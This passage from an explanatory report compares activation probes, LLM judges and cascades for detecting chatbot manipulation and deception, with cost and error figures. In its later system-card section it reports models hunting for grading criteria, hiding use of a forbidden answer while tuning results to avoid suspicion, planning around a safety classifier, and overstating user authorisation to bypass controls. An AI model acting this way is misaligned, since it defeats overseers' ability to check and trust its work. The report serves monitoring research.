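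Detectors need another check when text is translated into another language, because a phrase that sounds like ordinary politeness in one language may sound like pressure in another. Probes need this check too. Natarajan and colleagues ran all their experiments in English.

Judges need fewer labelled examples than probes, but validating a judge on a new tactic narrows the gap. If a judge catches 90 of 100 labelled examples of the tactic, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is roughly 84% to 96%, which is only moderately precise. A developer who has collected that many examples could train a probe on some of them, as long as the test examples stay separate.

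Judges may cope better with typos than last-token probes do. David and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare three language models' responses to original and misspelled prompts. It judged that the models had understood the same request in 94.6% of pairs. This is only indirect evidence, because the researchers didn't test how well a judge detects the malicious prompts.

### Shared and separate failures

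Probes and trained text classifiers can learn a topic or style from their training examples instead of learning to detect manipulation. An LLM judge avoids this training error, but few-shot examples in its prompt can have a similar effect. The threshold for any of the three detectors can also be wrong on a new subject, even when the detector still ranks replies well.

Some probe failures come from reading activations. A probe can respond to an instruction to deceive even when the reply is honest, and its accuracy can depend on which layer or token it reads. The probe's weights may also no longer fit the activations of a new version of the model.

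Adding a definition to a text detector and validating it is a more direct way to catch a new kind of guilt trip than using a probe. But a definition doesn't give the detector direct evidence of what the model believes, so a probe may help with a new kind of hidden lie. The transfer results suggest testing the probe on that kind of lie first.

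## Access, cost and using both detectors together

A phone company that rents its chatbot from an AI developer can save every conversation, so it could start using an LLM judge right away. It usually can't read the model's activations, so it would need the developer's help to use a probe. Access often determines which detector a company uses before it considers accuracy.

### Four levels of access

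Each row of the table also includes the access listed in the rows above it. An API is the interface a company's software uses to send text to someone else's model and receive replies.

| Access | Who usually has it | Detectors it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | Anyone with a saved conversation, such as a user who kept a chat or an auditor working from logs | Text classifiers, LLM judges, probes on a proxy model |
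| Transcript and follow-up questions | Users in a live chat, companies building on an API, most outside auditors | The same, plus the model's own answers about what it wrote |
| Log-probabilities | Companies and auditors whose API returns them | The same, plus the self-report score |
| Activations | The model's developer, anyone running an open-weight model, outside auditors by special arrangement | All of these, plus probes on the model that wrote the reply |

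People with the same level of access may see different amounts of text. A customer sees only the chatbot's replies. The phone company also has the instructions it wrote, and the developer can usually read the model's hidden reasoning, which many APIs withhold or summarise.

A company without access to log-probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times. In the earlier example, the probability of "No, I wasn't truthful" was 0.10 for a lying chatbot and 0.001 for an honest one. If the company replays the conversation and asks the question 50 times, the lying chatbot has a 99.5% chance of answering "No" at least once, compared with about 5% for the honest one. This is too slow to do for every reply, but it would work for an audit of a few hundred replies.

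A probe on a proxy model is in the first row because it needs only the text. JUSSA, which gives a judge a steered answer for comparison, belongs in the last row.

Open weights give full access only to the published model. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model to push its expensive plan and keeps the new weights private, an outsider can't find the hidden goal by examining the original model.

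A developer could also run a probe itself and return the score through the API. Its customers would not need access to the activations, but they would have to trust the developer's testing of the probe.

### Why probes are cheaper to run

A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads, so a judge with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe on vectors of 8,000 numbers needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or 16,000 per token, which is a million times fewer.

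The LLM judge also has to process its own prompt and generate a verdict. Kramár and colleagues note that using a model as capable as the chatbot to monitor every conversation could double the cost of the service.

The probe needs this little compute only because the chatbot has already produced the activations while writing its reply. With a proxy model, the operator has to run the proxy over the whole conversation first, which takes about as much compute as running a judge of the same size.

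Follow-up questions also add computation, and how much depends on where they are placed. Tillman and Mossing compared a prompt that names the category both before and after the passage with one that names it only afterwards. With the second prompt, the model can process the passage once and reuse that work for every category. If an operator checks a 2,000-token conversation for all eight manipulative cues, using a 30-token question for each, processing the conversation separately for each cue takes 8 × 2,030, or 16,240 tokens. Processing it once and adding the eight questions takes 2,240.

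### Two measured comparisons

Two studies measured the savings on real models, but neither tested for manipulation.

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) used probes to detect conversations in which a model's response could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice, whether or not the model manipulates anyone. They trained the probes on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B, using about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote, and tested them on six other datasets.

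The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as judges with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and used roughly a millionth of the computation. At a 1% false-positive rate, though, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best judge, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, caught 55%.

Both figures may overstate recall on ordinary traffic. GPT-4o labelled the test conversations from 1 to 10, and the researchers discarded those it scored from 4 to 7, which removed many borderline cases.

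Kramár and colleagues found that their probes, which detect cyberattack requests by reading the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the LLM judges. The table compares the probe they selected for further experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
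| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed when spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks missed when another model disguised them in a story | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted average of all errors | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The weighted average makes both detectors look more reliable than they are at catching attacks, because a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The researchers write that one version of their probe outperformed all the LLM judges, but in their main results its weighted error was 2.50%, worse than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2.21%). Their other claim, that the probe is "comparable at a far lower cost", is fairer.

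For manipulation, the result for attacks spread over several turns may be the most worrying. The probe missed about twice as many of these attacks as the judge did, and a chatbot can also build up pressure gradually. The experiment doesn't show that a manipulation probe would have the same weakness, but a developer should test for it.

### Keeping a detector up to date

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. If the developer replaces the chatbot with a model whose activation vectors have a different length, the old probe won't run. If the developer only fine-tunes the chatbot a little, the probe will still run, but its scores may shift without any obvious sign. The developer should plan to retrain the probe, reset its threshold and test it again whenever the model changes.

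Retraining a probe for a new model doesn't always require new labels. The developer can run the old labelled conversations through the new model and fit the probe's weights again. Only labels that depend on the model, such as those for denials of a hidden goal, have to be redone.

A judge reads text, so it works with the new chatbot straight away. The operator still needs to validate it, because the new model may write differently or use tactics that the judge's prompt doesn't cover. The operator also has to repeat the validation if the judge's provider updates or withdraws it, even when the chatbot hasn't changed.

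Adapting a probe to a new kind of conversation can take little data. McKenzie and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where they tested the probe raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples it rose above 0.97, higher than any of the LLM judges. But they didn't fine-tune the judges on the same examples, so the comparison favours the probe. They also kept the model the same, so these figures don't show how many examples a probe needs after a model update.

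Long conversations make probes more expensive to train. If a layer produces 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, its activations for a million-token prompt take up 16 gigabytes. Kramár and colleagues found that including very long prompts made training 22 times as expensive. They largely avoided this cost by designing probes that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones. One such probe had a weighted error of 2.53%, compared with 2.38% for an attention probe trained on long prompts.

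The probe's design affected its error much more than its random starting point did. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points. Keeping the trained probe that did best on validation data lowered the weighted error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with a typical one. Replacing the linear probe with the best design lowered it by 3.9 points.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap detector screens every reply and a more expensive one reads only the replies that the cheap one selects. If the probe catches a share *r* of the manipulative replies and the judge confirms a share *q* of those, then

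recall of the cascade = r × q

The cost per reply is the probe's cost plus the judge's cost multiplied by the share of replies that the probe passes on.

Suppose the phone company's chatbot writes a million replies a day, of which 1,000 are manipulative. All the rates here are assumptions. The judge costs $0.001 per reply, catches 90% of the manipulative replies it reads and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. The probe's cost is small enough to ignore. At a strict threshold, the probe catches 80% of the manipulative replies and flags 5% of the acceptable ones, and at a loose threshold it catches 95% and flags 20%.

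| Set-up | Replies the judge reads | Daily cost of the judge | Manipulative replies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone, strict threshold | 0 | $0 | 800 | 49,950 |
| Judge alone | 1,000,000 | $1,000 | 900 | 19,980 |
| Cascade, strict threshold | 50,750 | $51 | 720 | 999 |
| Cascade, loose threshold | 200,750 | $201 | 855 | 3,996 |

With the strict threshold, the cascade costs about a twentieth as much as the judge alone and cuts false alarms by 95%. About 42% of its alarms are correct, compared with 4% for the judge alone. But the cascade catches 180 fewer manipulative replies.

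At the strict threshold, the probe misses 200 manipulative replies. These never reach the judge, so even a perfect judge could raise the number caught to only 800. The loose threshold recovers most of the missed replies for another $150 a day. The first stage of a cascade should therefore usually have a loose threshold, since a false alarm there adds only one judge call.

The calculation assumes that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. The strict cascade catches 800 manipulative replies if the judge catches every one that the probe flags, and 700 if all of the judge's misses are among those replies. The number of false alarms is more uncertain, because both detectors could easily flag a reply that warns of a real deadline. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of the acceptable replies that the probe sent to it, instead of 2%, the strict cascade would raise 4,995 false alarms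 and only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

Some probe mistakes should be easy for a judge to correct. McKenzie and colleagues' probe classified a question about picking up a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency". Removing that word fixed the error. A judge that interpreted the question correctly would probably have dismissed the alarm.

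A judge can also reject correct alarms. If a probe flagged the fine-tuned chatbot's denial that it is pushing the $60 plan, a judge would have no reason to confirm the alarm. A cascade that requires the judge's agreement would discard cases like this, where the probe uses information that the judge lacks. A better second step for such alarms would be more follow-up questions, tests of the chatbot's behaviour across many conversations, or a human investigation.

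Kramár and colleagues partly avoid this problem with a cascade that has two thresholds. It uses the probe's classification when the probe's score is very low or very high, and sends the prompt to the judge only when the score falls in between. When the cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower weighted error than either detector alone. A cascade that cost about one-fiftieth as much as Flash also had a lower error than Flash alone. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared, so the evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

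Sending still more prompts to the judge eventually made the results worse, presumably because the judge was overruling more correct verdicts from the probe than wrong ones.

### Averaging the scores

An operator can also merge the two scores into one:

combined score = ½ (probe score + judge score)

The invented scores below show how this can help, and how it can fail.

| Reply | Manipulative? | Probe | Judge | Average |
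|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes up a deadline in calm wording | Yes | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Uses guilt without a false statement | Yes | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Gives honest advice about phone scams | No | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Falsely denies a hidden sales goal | Yes | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Explains how to reach the emergency services | No | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A threshold of 0.6 on the average catches the invented deadline and the guilt trip without false alarms. Neither detector could do this alone, because a probe threshold low enough to catch the guilt trip would also flag the scam advice, and a judge threshold low enough to catch the deadline would also flag the emergency information.

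Averaging gives a worse result for the false denial. The probe alone ranks it slightly above the scam advice, but the judge does not flag it, so its average score falls below that of the scam advice. Averaging works best when both detectors provide some evidence about the same behaviour.

The scores also need to be on similar scales. If the judge's scores range from 0 to 1 and the probe's all fall between 0.4 and 0.5, the average will mostly reflect the judge's score. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes systematically underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o's labels. Instead of averaging, an operator with labelled examples could fit a logistic regression to the two scores to estimate how much weight to give each.

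Averaging the probe's and judge's scores for every reply doesn't reduce the cost of judging, because the judge still has to run on every reply. McKenzie and colleagues therefore combined averaging with a cascade. They ranked the conversations by probe score, sent the ones closest to the median to an LLM monitor, and averaged the two scores for those. For the rest, they used the probe's score alone.

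The cascade often matched an LLM monitor with a half to a third of the computation. For example, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters did about as well when it read only 40% of the conversations as when it read all of them. Adding a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters also improved results, even though that model alone did worse than the probe, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No combination beat the best judge, Llama 3.3 70B, but the cascade came close to its accuracy with much less computation.

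Choosing conversations near the median makes sense on McKenzie and colleagues' test data, where half of the conversations were high-stakes, but it would work badly for rare behaviour. If the phone company sent the judge the middle 10% of its million replies, ranked from about 450,000 to 550,000, nearly all of them would be honest, because almost all of the 1,000 manipulative replies should rank far higher. The company should choose a band near its alarm threshold instead.

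A cheaper text classifier can run on everything alongside the probe. *Activation Monitoring*, an earlier study of harmful content, found that the errors of probes and text classifiers were uncorrelated. If a probe caught 60% of manipulative replies, a classifier caught 70%, and their misses were independent, flagging every reply that either one flagged would catch 1 − 0.4 × 0.3, or 88%. If each wrongly flagged 1% of acceptable replies, the pair would wrongly flag about 2%. It is unknown whether their errors would also be uncorrelated on manipulation, and training both detectors on the same doubtful labels would probably make them share some mistakes.

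### Showing the judge the probe's scores

A judge could also take the probe's scores as input along with the text. A jump in the score at "midnight" might then lead it to check the deadline more carefully.

In *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) tested this approach on deception. They compared a monitor that received the probe's output for each token with one that didn't, and called the difference in performance the "black-to-white performance boost". For instance, if the probe's output raised a monitor's AUROC from 0.85 to 0.88, the boost would be 0.03. They describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging".

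This test is demanding because it measures only what the probe adds to the text. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 could produce no boost if the judge already detects the same lies. We therefore expect small boosts on contextual falsehoods, where the transcript contains the evidence, and larger ones on introspective falsehoods. A small boost could also mean that the judge gives the probe's scores the wrong weight. Stating in the judge's prompt how often the probe is right at each score might help.

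McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether reading activations has any advantage besides using less compute. Their experiments couldn't settle this, because the evidence that a conversation is high-stakes is in the text.

### What developers report using

Google has deployed probes in public versions of Gemini to detect misuse for cyberattacks, not manipulation. Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed this deployment.

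Developers also publish system cards, which are reports on a model's testing and safety. In its 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes a cascade that it used during training to look for several kinds of bad behaviour, including deception. Its first stage used features from a sparse autoencoder instead of linear probes, and the process had four steps:

1. Anthropic identified features that matched a list of concepts, such as deception and unsafe behaviour.
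2. It regularly sampled training transcripts and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. It removed groups where the feature had an innocent explanation, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction.
4. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

The third step removes the kind of false alarm that Apollo's probes also raised. Anthropic presents the results as case studies, which show that the method can find real problems but don't measure what share of them it catches.

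One of the features is labeled "strategic manipulation", but it didn't detect manipulation in the sense used here. In one case it was active while the model searched a computer's files for the criteria used to grade its work, which didn't involve persuading anyone.

Another case is closer to deception. An earlier version of the model wasn't supposed to read certain database records, but it accidentally saw the answer to its task and submitted it without saying so. Features for avoiding suspicion and strategic manipulation were active while it also widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. But the model had written in its reasoning that the margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight", so a judge that read the reasoning could have caught it too.

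In a third case, the text did not mention concealment. A safety classifier had blocked the model from adding a dangerous setting to a script, and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but a second tool, which turns activations into written descriptions, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that this was wrong. An active feature on its own is therefore weak evidence of intent.

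Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring uncovered, but says it never used the features directly as a training signal. Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection instead of changing its behaviour.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, covers both deception and manipulation. Its automated audit of the model's behaviour has a section on misleading users. Anthropic also monitored its staff's use of the model and found rare cases where the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised, but no long-term strategic deception.

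The card also reports that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than recent Claude models to state something it knew to be false when its instructions asked for this and it judged the harm to be low. A company's sales script could contain such a request. The model was among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which Anthropic treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. This would most affect a judge that relies on the reasoning.

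The card's test of harmful manipulation instead measured how well a version of the model without safeguards could run an influence campaign. That version scored in the range linked to one of Anthropic's risk thresholds. Anthropic calls the result inconclusive because the test appears to be too easy for current models and the targets were simulated.
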